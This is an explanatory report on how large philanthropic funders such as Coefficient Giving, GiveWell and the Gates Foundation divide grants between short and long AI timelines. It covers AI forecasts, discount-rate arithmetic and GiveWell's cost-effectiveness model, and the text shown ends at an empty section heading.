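# How major philanthropic funders split budgets between short and long AI timelines

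## What are short- and long-timeline bets, and who is placing them?

Large charitable funders pay for work whose benefits arrive at different times. A mosquito net protects a child this year, while a new vaccine may take a decade or more to reach a clinic. Some funders also pay for work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). How much funding each kind of work should get depends partly on when such AI will arrive, which nobody knows. This question is especially relevant to three large organizations: Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), GiveWell, which researches charities, and the Gates Foundation.

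Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. Because the definition is based on effects, a system able to do any office job would not count until firms and governments had used it to change how people live and work. AI timelines are a person's or group's probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. People often summarize them as a single year, usually the median, but the rest of the distribution matters to a funder too. Someone with a median of 2035 may still see a one-in-four chance that transformative AI comes after 2055, and their case for funding a program that would produce results in 2050 depends largely on that chance.

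A short-timeline bet is a grant that is most valuable if transformative AI arrives within a few years, such as paying engineers to protect AI companies' models from theft before 2028. A long-timeline bet is a grant whose benefits come over decades and depend on the world changing slowly in the meantime. Funding better primary schooling is an example, since the pupils gain as adults only if schooling still raises their pay.

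### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Published forecasts for very capable AI run from 2027 to the second half of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions from the same month, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviewed prediction markets and models that project from computing power in the spring, when their central estimates were in the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a standing panel of experts surveyed in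 April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median arrival year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, had a median of 2047.

These groups were not all forecasting the same thing. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists also had to predict when most of them would agree that such a system exists, which may be some time after it is built. Definitions can move a date by decades. The latest large expert survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* had a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence"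 but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Neither is quite transformative AI. The closest match is probably another Forecasting Research Institute question, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance to an impact comparable to electricity, and another 35% to a larger one, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

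The panel's 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel considered 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Even the cautious forecasters therefore see a large chance that very capable AI will arrive before a program funded today produces results in 25 years.

The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. A model passed three hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated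 it. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, this second finding matters as much as the first.

The panel also answered before the news that prompted the forecasts of 2027. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at roughly twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. They now think it likely that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI company could do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

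Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence about automating AI research is not evidence about automating other work, which may have to wait for data from fields outside AI. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains more of the speed-up than METR allowed. He distrusts Anthropic staff's reports of working up to 12 times faster with AI, since answers OpenAI collected from its researchers imply a figure nearer 1.3. The first objection matters most for philanthropy, because AI affects a clinic in Malawi through medicines, wages and government budgets, which need not speed up when AI research does.

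The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that all had shortened their estimates in recent years but none was especially reliable. A funder that plans around a single date, early or late, is therefore claiming more knowledge than the forecasters have.

### Sorting grants by when they pay off

Grants differ both in how soon they help and in what has to be true for them to help at all.

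| Kind of grant | Examples | When it pays off | What the payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick direct aid | Bednets against malaria | Within months, until the nets wear out | Nets reaching people at risk |
| Slow benefits | Deworming, education, vaccine research | Often ten years or more later | The world changing slowly enough that the later gains still matter |
| Work on AI risks | Safety research, new safety organizations | When dangerous AI systems appear | The danger being real, and the work being ready in time |
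| Preparation for an AI-changed economy | AI tools for clinics and farms, help for displaced workers | As the use of AI spreads | The tools or help reaching people who would otherwise miss out |

It is easy to run together "short timeline" and "AI cause", and the bednet shows why that is a mistake. Among the grants that Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes is $62.6 million for net campaigns in four Nigerian states. It pays for more than 16 million nets to protect over 27 million people, or a little over $2 a person. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports another grant, made in August, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Neither grant has anything to do with AI, and both pay off fast. Strictly speaking a bednet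 is not a short-timeline bet either, because the child who avoids malaria next year avoids it whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2068. Short timelines improve the case for nets only by comparison, by weakening the case for slower programs. (There is a complication: a child who survives has decades of life ahead, and what those decades are like does depend on AI.)

Programs with slow benefits are more exposed to early AI. Most of the expected gain from deworming pills comes from higher earnings once the treated children have grown up. *The road to 2045*, a letter from Gates Foundation chief executive Mark Suzman, mentions other slow programs, including trials of what would be the first new tuberculosis vaccine in over a century and research on maize and sorghum that would draw their own fertilizer from the air. The crops will probably take at least a decade to reach farmers. If AI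 transforms plant science before then, the research might prove unnecessary, or it might let farmers benefit sooner. Early AI therefore does not always weaken the case for a slow program, but it makes the program's value much harder to estimate.

Some AI grants also take years to produce results. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. These results took most of a decade, and the grant would have achieved much less had transformative AI arrived in 2021. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, is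 based on the view that the world is not ready for transformative AI. If transformative AI comes very soon, even some of those new organizations may start too late.

Preparing for an AI-changed economy is the loosest category, and much of it does not need transformative AI. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*. A tool that helps a nurse sort patients can be useful with today's AI. Retraining workers for jobs that survive automation is riskier, because the funder has to guess which jobs those will be.

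### The funders

Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors and directs their grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its giving had passed $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It funds global health, economic growth, housing reform, farm animal welfare, AI safety and protection against pandemics, so it has to weigh AI against health within a single organization.

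GiveWell looks for programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar and recommends them to donors. It granted $418 million between February 2025 and January 2026, with contributions from more than 30,000 donors. Malaria received the largest share, followed by vaccination, malnutrition treatment and safe water, according to GiveWell's *February 2026 Updates* (2026). At the time, it planned to grant at least $500 million in 2026. By July, it expected to grant nearly $1 billion or more, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

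Most of the change comes from one donor. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a July announcement from Coefficient Giving, raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge. On 30 November, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Adding Coefficient Giving's spending to GiveWell's therefore counts many of the same dollars twice.

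The Gates Foundation is much larger than either. It spends Bill Gates's fortune and past gifts from the investor Warren Buffett. It plans to spend another $200 billion before it closes at the end of 2045, an average of about $10 billion a year. Over 70% of its funding goes to preventing the deaths of mothers and children and to fighting infectious disease, and it expects that share to grow. It also supports agriculture in poor countries and education in the United States. It is enthusiastic about AI, but mainly as a tool for these goals.

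### Three decisions that people confuse

A funder makes at least three separate decisions: which causes to support, how fast to spend, and which assumptions to put into the model that compares one grant with another. A large new commitment may therefore not reflect a judgment about AI, though observers tend to read it as one.

Coefficient Giving has historically tried to set its budgets so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds, and to move money toward a fund where it would do more. AI timelines can greatly affect these budgets because they change how urgent safety work is and how much slower programs are worth.

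A funder can change how fast it spends without changing which causes it funds. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. Reid gives two further reasons for the November commitment. One is that much more money for global health is likely to arrive in the next few years, so a dollar buys more now than it will once other donors are funding similar programs. The other is that grantees need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. The AI boom is producing many of the fortunes from which the new money may come, but neither reason is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

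Assumptions are easier to miss because they sit in a spreadsheet. The most important one here is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of later benefits. A higher rate cuts the estimated value of schooling far more than that of bednets. An analyst who raises it can change which programs look worth funding without anyone deciding to favor one cause or to spend faster.

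In a letter published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that continued fast progress now looked to him like the default. He expected total giving to rise significantly. But he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff time was scarce and he would rather help start organizations able to absorb far more money in 2027 and 2028. A reader who looked only at the 2026 AI budget could therefore wrongly conclude that he did not take short timelines seriously.

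Such misreadings are easier when a funder's total budget is growing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced in September that its giving in this area would accelerate through 2027. In a separate post, Coefficient Giving said it was urgently scaling its work on AI and biosecurity because transformative AI may arrive soon. Both areas can grow at once, and if a funder's total budget doubles, its AI spending can double without changing AI's share.

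## How does an earlier arrival of AI change what a grant is worth?

To compare a bednet with a year of schooling, an analyst has to put benefits from different years on one scale. The usual method is discounting. The analyst picks a discount rate, r, and divides a benefit that arrives t years from now by (1 + r)^t to get its present value. At 4%, $100 in ten years has a present value of about $68, and $100 in forty years about $21. The value of the whole program is the sum of the present values for every year.

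HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide for judging public projects, builds its standard rate of 3.5% from three reasons to count a later benefit for less. Two percentage points reflect growth, because if people will be richer later, an extra pound will matter less to them. Half a point reflects plain impatience. The remaining point is for catastrophic risk, meaning unpredictable events that an appraisal would normally leave out. The Treasury discounts health benefits at only 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. It also warns that its rates may not suit foreign aid, since growth and the chance of catastrophe differ between countries.

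AI timelines enter through the allowance for disruptive events. GiveWell's discount rate has a similar part, called temporal uncertainty.

### From an arrival date to a yearly rate

Suppose a forecaster's median for transformative AI is T years away. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every year, as long as it has not happened yet. This yearly chance is the hazard, h. The chance that AI has still not arrived after T years is (1 − h)^T, which must equal one half because T is the median. So:

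h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

A median five years away gives a hazard of about 12.9% a year. Ten years gives 6.7%, and twenty gives 3.4%.

If arrival would cancel every later benefit, a benefit due in year t survives with probability (1 − h)^t. This probability shrinks over time as a discounted value does, so the hazard h behaves like an addition to the discount rate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive this result for a constant risk of human extinction. If arrival would cancel only a share of later benefits, a rough correction is to multiply h by that share. With a median arrival time of ten years and a share of 45%, the addition is about three percentage points.

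Three points can matter a great deal. Take an invented program that produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, starting in year 9, much as a health program for small children might raise their wages once they grow up. Its present value is:

(1 + r)^−8 × (1 − (1 + r)^−40) / r

The second part values forty yearly benefits as if they began next year, and the first part pushes them back by eight years. The program is worth about 14.5 times one year's benefit at a 4% discount rate, 11.6 times at 5% and 7.8 times at 7%. Going from 4% to 7% removes about 46% of the program's value, but less than 6% of the value of a single benefit that arrives in year 2.

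The gap is wider if a grant's benefits stop when AI arrives. The values below discount each year's benefit at 4% a year and multiply it by the chance that AI has not yet arrived.

| Median arrival | Yearly hazard | 40-year program (14.5 without AI) | Single benefit in year 2 (0.92 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 1.2 | 0.70 |

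Multiplying the hazard by the share of later benefits lost is a shortcut that becomes inaccurate over long periods. If arrival cancels half of later benefits, the expected benefit in any year is always at least half of what it would have been, but the shortcut raises the discount rate, which pushes the expected benefit toward zero. With a ten-year median, the shortcut values the 40-year program at 7.3, while the full calculation gives 9.0. The shortcut therefore undervalues long programs, for which AI timelines matter most.

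### What arrival does to a benefit

Choosing the share is harder. It represents a guess about what the world will be like for the people a grant helps, and several quite different things could happen to them.

Human extinction ends every benefit of a grant, including the remaining years of a child whom a bednet saved. The grant's value then depends on the date of extinction, which may differ from the date AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner include scenarios in which humanity dies out immediately after AI takes control and others in which it dies out later. In the later cases, the grant keeps producing benefits until extinction.

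Abundance could make a grant's benefits redundant. In the favorable scenario that Growiec and Prettner describe, output grows about as fast as computing power has, historically 20–30% a year. Even at 20%, incomes would rise about sixfold in a decade, and a program that added $100 a year to somebody's income would hardly matter by then. But many programs, such as schooling, raise wages by a percentage rather than a fixed sum. Economists often assume that a 10% raise does a person as much good at any income. The research organization Rethink Priorities noted in a 2023 review of discounting that, under this assumption, the growth part of the discount rate disappears when benefits are percentage gains. So growth alone does not make schooling redundant. Something also has to stop schooling from raising incomes, such as machines doing the jobs the pupils trained for.

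A grant's benefits may also last for years because AI is slow to reach the recipients. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, a forum discussion, opens with the argument that anyone expecting rapid AI-driven growth should be much less keen on deworming. One participant replied that the relevant date is when AI improves recipients' lives enough to undercut the program, not when it is invented, and that earlier technological booms were slow to help people far from the new industries. Another answered that the Industrial Revolution probably did more against poverty in low- and middle-income countries than any known health program has. Both can be right, because a very large benefit that takes decades to spread would leave most of a 20-year program's value intact.

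With a ten-year median and full cancellation, the 40-year program was worth 3.6. If AI takes another ten years to reach the recipients, the program's value doubles to 7.2.

There are good reasons to expect some lag. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) points out that new medicines and diagnostic tools still need clinics, supply chains and trained staff, and that companies will continue to prioritize drugs they can sell in richer markets. The report does not consider superintelligence, so its argument is strongest for the early years of the transition. A shortage of trained staff may not cause the same delay once AI can do their work.

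The same report raises the possibility that AI will leave some poor countries worse off. Factories have moved to these countries because labor there is cheap, and automation in rich countries weakens the reason to move. Schooling might then raise pay by less than expected, while a cash transfer would do more good because the family receiving it would be poorer.

Finally, if AI brings longer and better lives, saving a child now is worth more than it would be with an ordinary lifespan. Nardo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with sending $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. Nardo's model measures a benefit by the change in the logarithm of a person's lifetime welfare. It assumes that superintelligence, if it comes, arrives in 50 years, extends lives to 1,000 years and makes each year 1,000 times better. With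 no chance of superintelligence, the cash scores 6.93 and saving the child scores 2.77. At a 50% chance, saving the child scores higher, at 7.46 compared with 3.47 for the cash.

Nardo says that the inputs are made up, and some of them are odd. The two options are meant to start out equally good, but the cash starts 2.5 times ahead, partly because Nardo assumes that a single year's salary doubles a person's lifetime welfare. The model also leaves out extinction. If superintelligence killed everyone in ten years, the child's score by the same formula would be 1.10. With that outcome included, the prospect of superintelligence would still raise the value of saving the child unless extinction were more than five times as likely as the good outcome. This result depends heavily on the formula's logarithm, which gives a lot of weight to a child's first extra years.

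Coey (2026) calculates that if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would exceed 1,000 years. Stopping the rise in death rates at age 70 would give a 70-year-old about 50 more years instead of 15. These figures are not evidence that medicine will achieve either result, or that the treatment will reach Zambia.

### Why the correction can go either way

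Another invented example shows how much the mix of outcomes matters. Suppose AI arrives in exactly ten years. There is a 50% chance that it spreads too slowly to affect either program. Otherwise it brings extinction or rapid abundance, and both cancel the rest of the 40-year income program. A child saved today would normally live 60 more years, but would live only 10 more in the case of extinction and 90 more in the case of abundance.

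| Chances if AI arrives in ten years | Income program (present value) | Saved child (expected further years) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, for comparison | 14.5 | 60 |
| 10% extinction, 40% abundance, 50% slow spread | 7.9 | 67 |
| 40% extinction, 10% abundance, 50% slow spread | 7.9 | 43 |

Swapping the chances of extinction and abundance makes no difference to the income program, but it turns a gain for the child into a large loss. Two analysts with identical AI timelines could therefore adjust the value of a bednet in opposite directions. Applying a single "AI discount" to every program is also a mistake, because in the middle row AI raises the value of saving the child, so the correct discount there would be negative.

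The benefit of AI safety work comes when AI arrives, so a higher chance of arrival each year usually makes a safety grant more valuable. Suppose a research project needs three years to produce anything and becomes obsolete after ten. The chance that AI arrives in that window is 19% if the median arrival time is twenty years, 31% if it is ten and 41% if it is five. With a median of two years, the chance drops to 32%, because AI would often arrive before the research was ready. Shorter timelines therefore favor safety grants only up to a point, which depends on how quickly the grantee can work.

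Such protection may also deserve a lower discount rate, which would raise its present value. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, recommend a rate of 1.5% instead of 3% for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. Work against AI disasters seems to fit this description, though they do not discuss it.

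### When a constant rate is a poor fit

All of this can go into a discount rate only if the chance of arrival is about the same each year. Some forecasts come close to meeting that condition. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Those figures imply that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has roughly a 9% chance of arriving each year, both before and after 2029.

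Other forecasts do not imply a constant hazard. One forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an August post from the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, and an 80% chance by January 2035. A constant hazard that gives 60% by 2030 would give about 90% by 2035, so the forecast implies a falling hazard, of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year from then until 2035. This milestone falls well short of transformative AI, and the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. In the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the hazard rises from about 1.7% a year until 2039 to 2.6% a year from then until 2065.

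A long tail in the timeline forecast matters most for slow programs. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive within five years and a 50% chance that it is more than fifty years away, the 40-year program is worth 7.2, because it has a 50% chance of delivering its full benefit. That is six times the 1.2 that the constant-hazard table above gives for the same five-year median.

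A constant hazard rate is wrong in a different way when the forecast has a sharp peak. If AI will almost certainly arrive in year 10, benefits in the first eight years are safe, but a constant 6.7% annual hazard cuts the expected value of a benefit due in year 8 by 43%. It also implies a 25% chance of receiving a benefit due in year 20, which is almost certainly lost on this forecast.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate also raises the value of distant benefits. In a simple example from Freeman and Groom, if the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the effective rate is 2% for very short periods but 1.76% at fifty years and 1.57% at a hundred. Far in the future, nearly all the remaining value comes from the 1% case. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, an entry in a contest for criticism of GiveWell's work, makes the same point about charity: an analyst should average the program's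 value over the possible rates rather than use the average rate. For the invented program, equal odds of 2% and 6% give an average value of 16.4, which is 13% more than the value at 4%. Doubt about AI timelines therefore weakens the case against slow programs, even when the average hazard stays the same.

The alternative is scenario-weighting, in which the analyst lists a few possible futures, each with a date, an outcome for the recipients and a probability. They then value the grant in each future at an ordinary discount rate and take the weighted average. This method can account for a peak, a tail or a lag, and for futures in which AI makes the grant worth more.

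Freeman and Groom give similar general advice. They want the discount rate to reflect only how far off a benefit is and how closely it moves with society's overall fortunes, and they would account for the risk of obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits. For projects large enough that they might change the economy's growth rate, they recommend replacing standard rates with an explicit welfare analysis. A bednet grant is nowhere near that large, but valuing it across the arrival of transformative AI poses much the same difficulty.

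Scenarios also have drawbacks, because each one needs a probability and a description that nobody can check. One commenter on *GiveWell misuses discount rates* observed that a more complex model has more chances for error. Scenarios are probably not worth the trouble for a grant whose benefits arrive within two years. But if the benefits arrive over forty years, even three rough scenarios are likely to be better than a single discount rate, because the analyst has to state whether AI is assumed to kill the recipients, enrich them or leave them unaffected.

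## Does GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model allow for AI?

GiveWell's model leaves room for AI in its discount rate, but GiveWell's published explanations include no separate figure for it. When a program raises incomes years from now, GiveWell usually discounts the gain by 4% a year. Of this, 1.4 percentage points are for temporal uncertainty, which GiveWell describes broadly enough to include transformative AI. Since 2022, critics have argued that 1.4 points is too low.

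### The parts of the 4%

The latest detailed explanation appears to be a short internal note that GiveWell (2020) published, warning that it had not formally vetted the note. In it, GiveWell researcher James Snowden considered five reasons to discount and added up the results.

| Component | Yearly rate | GiveWell's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 1.7% | If consumption grows 3% a year, people will be richer later and a gain will matter less to them |
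| Temporal uncertainty | 1.4% | An unforeseen event or a longer-term change may prevent the benefits |
| Compounding non-monetary benefits | 0.9% | Money now can reduce stress and improve nutrition, and those gains build on themselves |
| Recipients' impatience | 0% | People use savings accounts to restrain themselves, so their preference for early benefits is often involuntary |
| Donors' impatience | 0% | GiveWell does not prefer early benefits for their own sake |

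Much of this is judgment. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities review, Kudymowa and Hu quote an email from Snowden about the 0.9%, which began as 1.9%. Snowden wanted to cut it to zero after evidence that the gains from one charity's cash transfers faded. His colleague Caitlin McGugan thought some benefits would still compound, so they halved it as a compromise. McGugan also preferred an overall rate of 6%, though she thought 4% reasonable.

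The 1.4% for temporal uncertainty is Snowden's judgment of the yearly chance that something stops the expected benefits from happening. His examples are "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability". Transformative AI is by definition a major change in economic structure, so it belongs here, but 1.4% is a small allowance for it. Even if the whole 1.4% were for AI, with nothing left for wars, pandemics or coups, it would correspond to a median arrival about 49 years away, or around 2069 counting from the date of the note.

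GiveWell's 2026 posts about its research plans do not give a discount rate, so the current rate may not be exactly 4%. Readers can test other rates. In *Notes on how to engage with our cost-effectiveness analysis*, GiveWell invites them to copy its workbook, which has a sheet for moral weights and the discount rate, and enter their own numbers.

### Which programs depend on the rate

The rate applies mainly to income gains, which make up most of deworming's estimated benefit. GiveWell also assumes that children who avoid malaria or vitamin A deficiency will earn somewhat more as adults, but those earnings are in addition to the lives saved.

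GiveWell has discounted deaths averted at lower rates, though not always at the same one. The 2020 note applies no discount to them. Joshi, writing in 2022 for the charity analysts SoGive, found a 0.5% rate for deaths averted in GiveWell's model of one vaccination program, and Kudymowa and Hu reported in 2023 that GiveWell discounted health benefits at 1.4%. The differences hardly matter for a program that works quickly, since even a rate of 1.4% a year reduces the value of a death averted in three years by only about 4%.

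Joshi put higher rates into a copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how they would affect each charity. Most of his results compare a charity with giving cash to poor households, which GiveWell used as its benchmark.

| Program | Change at a 5% rate | Change at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (four charities) | −17.4% to −18.5% | −63.6% to −67.8% |
| Malaria nets | −4.8% | −14.3% |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | −3.3% | −8.7% |
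| Vitamin A | −0.1% | +3.4% |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | +1.3% | +9.0% |

The programs in the last two rows gain only relative to cash, because they lose less of their value than cash does at a higher rate. Cash loses 2.3% at 5% and 11.2% at 10%. The figures for nets come from an earlier stage of GiveWell's calculation, before GiveWell adjusts for what other funders would have done. The fall for deworming is large enough to change a funding decision. At 10%, the SCI Foundation, a deworming charity, drops from 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash to 4.3 times.

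### How many points should AI add?

In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, OscarD (2022) argued that the 1.4% was incompatible with what many AI safety researchers believed about transformative AI (TAI). GiveWell might have good reasons to expect TAI later, but OscarD worried that it was disagreeing with those researchers by accident.

OscarD used two forecasts from August 2022. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and a survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts had a median of 2059. If the yearly chance stays constant, these dates imply 3.8% and 1.9% a year. OscarD assumed that much of GiveWell's existing 1.4 points was for dangers other than AI, kept some of it, and arrived at total discount rates of about 7% and 5%. At 7%, the estimated cost-effectiveness of the deworming charities falls by 45–46%. At 5%, it falls by 19%, slightly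 more than in Joshi's table, probably because Joshi was comparing deworming with cash.

Joshi also thought GiveWell's discount rate was too low, but AI had little to do with it. He estimated temporal uncertainty at 2.3%: 1 percentage point for pandemics, 0.5 each for nuclear war and other conflict, 0.2 for other events, and 0.1 for AI. His overall rate was 4.8%, after a small reduction to account for uncertainty about the right rate. Using this rate lowers the value of deworming by about 15%. Joshi called these numbers tentative and chose several of them quickly.

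Joshi added 0.1 percentage points for AI and OscarD added as much as 3.8 because they counted different outcomes. Joshi counted only human extinction, starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes it within a century. OscarD assumed that any arrival of transformative AI would end the benefit. GiveWell's definition covers economic upheaval as well as catastrophe, so 0.1 is too low for this component unless AI is very unlikely to make deworming redundant in ways other than extinction. But 3.8 is right only if AI ends all of the benefit as soon as it arrives. OscarD's totals also leave only about half a point for all other dangers combined. With Joshi's 2.2 points for those dangers and OscarD's 3.8 for AI, the overall rate would be 8.6%.

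Commenters on OscarD's post said that AI may be slow to reach the poorest countries and may make a saved life longer or better. OscarD, who had implicitly pictured either a quick collapse or economic growth of at least 20% a year, agreed that a lag would weaken the conclusion. In the previous section's hypothetical 40-year income program, a ten-year lag before the extra three points begin reduces the loss in value from 46% to 29%. GiveWell did not defend its 1.4% in the discussion.

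Forecasts have changed since 2022, so we repeated OscarD's calculation with newer ones. Compared with its value at a 4% rate, the hypothetical program loses about a quarter of its value on the timeline of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and nearly 80% on the Metaculus forecast with a median of 2033. Both results probably overstate the loss, because the forecasts are of AGI, which may come well before AI transforms the economy, and because the calculation doesn't allow for any lag.

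### The review GiveWell commissioned

In June and July 2023, Kudymowa and Hu reviewed the rate at GiveWell's request. They read academic and policy literature, compared the rates that governments, development banks and charities use, and spoke with 15 experts and stakeholders. They looked for compelling reasons to change GiveWell's figures instead of working out new ones, which tends to leave existing figures in place when evidence is thin.

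They recommended 4.3%. The increase came from a higher growth forecast for sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and from a small correction to GiveWell's arithmetic, not from any consideration of AI.

Kudymowa and Hu tentatively advised GiveWell to keep 1.4% for temporal uncertainty, with low confidence and after spending little time on it. Their main reason was that the figure looked roughly in line with other estimates from organizations linked to effective altruism, which ran from about 0.1% to 2.3%. This is weak support, because most of those estimates cover extinction or large catastrophes, while GiveWell's 1.4% also has to cover economic change. Coefficient Giving, then still Open Philanthropy, told them that its global health staff generally used 0.225% a year for extinction risk when benefits lay more than 25 years away, and that it planned more work on the question soon. Kudymowa and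 Hu did not convert any AI timeline into a discount rate. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, OscarD's companion post, proposed using a range of possible rates, but they had agreed with GiveWell to leave that proposal out of their review.

They did find a problem that could matter almost as much as AI. Economists use a number called η (eta) for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If it is 1.59, the dollar is worth only a third as much. GiveWell uses 1 when it values income gains but 1.59 when it sets the discount rate. Because GiveWell measures income gains in percentages, the part of the rate for rising incomes is approximately:

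(η − 1) × g

Here g is yearly consumption growth. With η at 1.59 and g at 3.3%, this term is about 2%. With η at 1, it is zero and the overall rate drops to 2.3%. Kudymowa and Hu recommended using the same η throughout but didn't say which value to use.

The hypothetical 40-year program is worth about 50% more at a discount rate of 2.3% than at 4%. If GiveWell lowered its rate to 2.3% and then added OscarD's three percentage points for AI, the rate would be 5.3% and the program would be worth about 25% less than at 4%. OscarD's figure of 45–46% for deworming therefore holds only if the rest of GiveWell's method stays the same.

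AI could also affect the discount rate through the same formula's term for rising incomes. If AI doubled growth in poor countries from 3% to 6% and η stayed at 1.59, that term would rise from about 1.8% to 3.5%. An analyst who also raised the temporal uncertainty term because of the same growth would be counting it twice.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three outside evaluations of the review. The evaluators generally agreed that GiveWell should not discount for impatience, but they disagreed about η and about how to discount health. One criticism was that GiveWell applies its 4% discount rate to percentage gains in income, which means it discounts a fixed sum of money by more than 4% when incomes are growing. If incomes grow by 3% a year, an extra $100 is a smaller percentage gain each year, so the total discount on it is about 7%. This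 is closer than 4% to the 10–12% that Joshi reports for the World Bank.

### What GiveWell has said about AI

In 2026, GiveWell has written about AI mainly as a tool for its own researchers. Its May plan, *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), described using AI for literature reviews and for checking research. GiveWell was also tracking how well AI does its researchers' work, partly to "prepare for future jumps in AI capability". The plan also listed AI applications in global health as something GiveWell might fund.

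At a webinar in June, an audience member asked whether GiveWell staff use large language models to evaluate grants (transcript, *Looking Back to Give Better*, 2026). Program director Alex Cohen mentioned a tool that collects survey data for GiveWell's models, and said that chatbots had become much better at spotting possible flaws in its research. According to a podcast recorded in August, GiveWell by then had an AI system that could catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models under human supervision, but had found AI less useful for criticizing its research.

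GiveWell has not presented AI timelines as a reason for its growth either. In July, it attributed its growth to a larger and more experienced team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower cost-effectiveness bar. It expected substantial new philanthropic money in the coming years but gave no date for transformative AI.

GiveWell may still have a view on AI timelines, though none of these statements describes an adjustment for them. Preparing for jumps in AI capability implies some expectation about AI, and staff may have discussed arrival dates privately. They may also have decided that a different discount rate would not change what they fund. A staff member gave a similar answer when a donor asked how GiveWell's advice would change if only the next five years mattered, or at a discount rate of roughly 10%. The staff member said the higher rate would lower the estimated income benefits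 of all four top charities, make deworming look worse, and affect some funding gaps more than others, but probably would not change which charities GiveWell recommended.

### What a different rate would change

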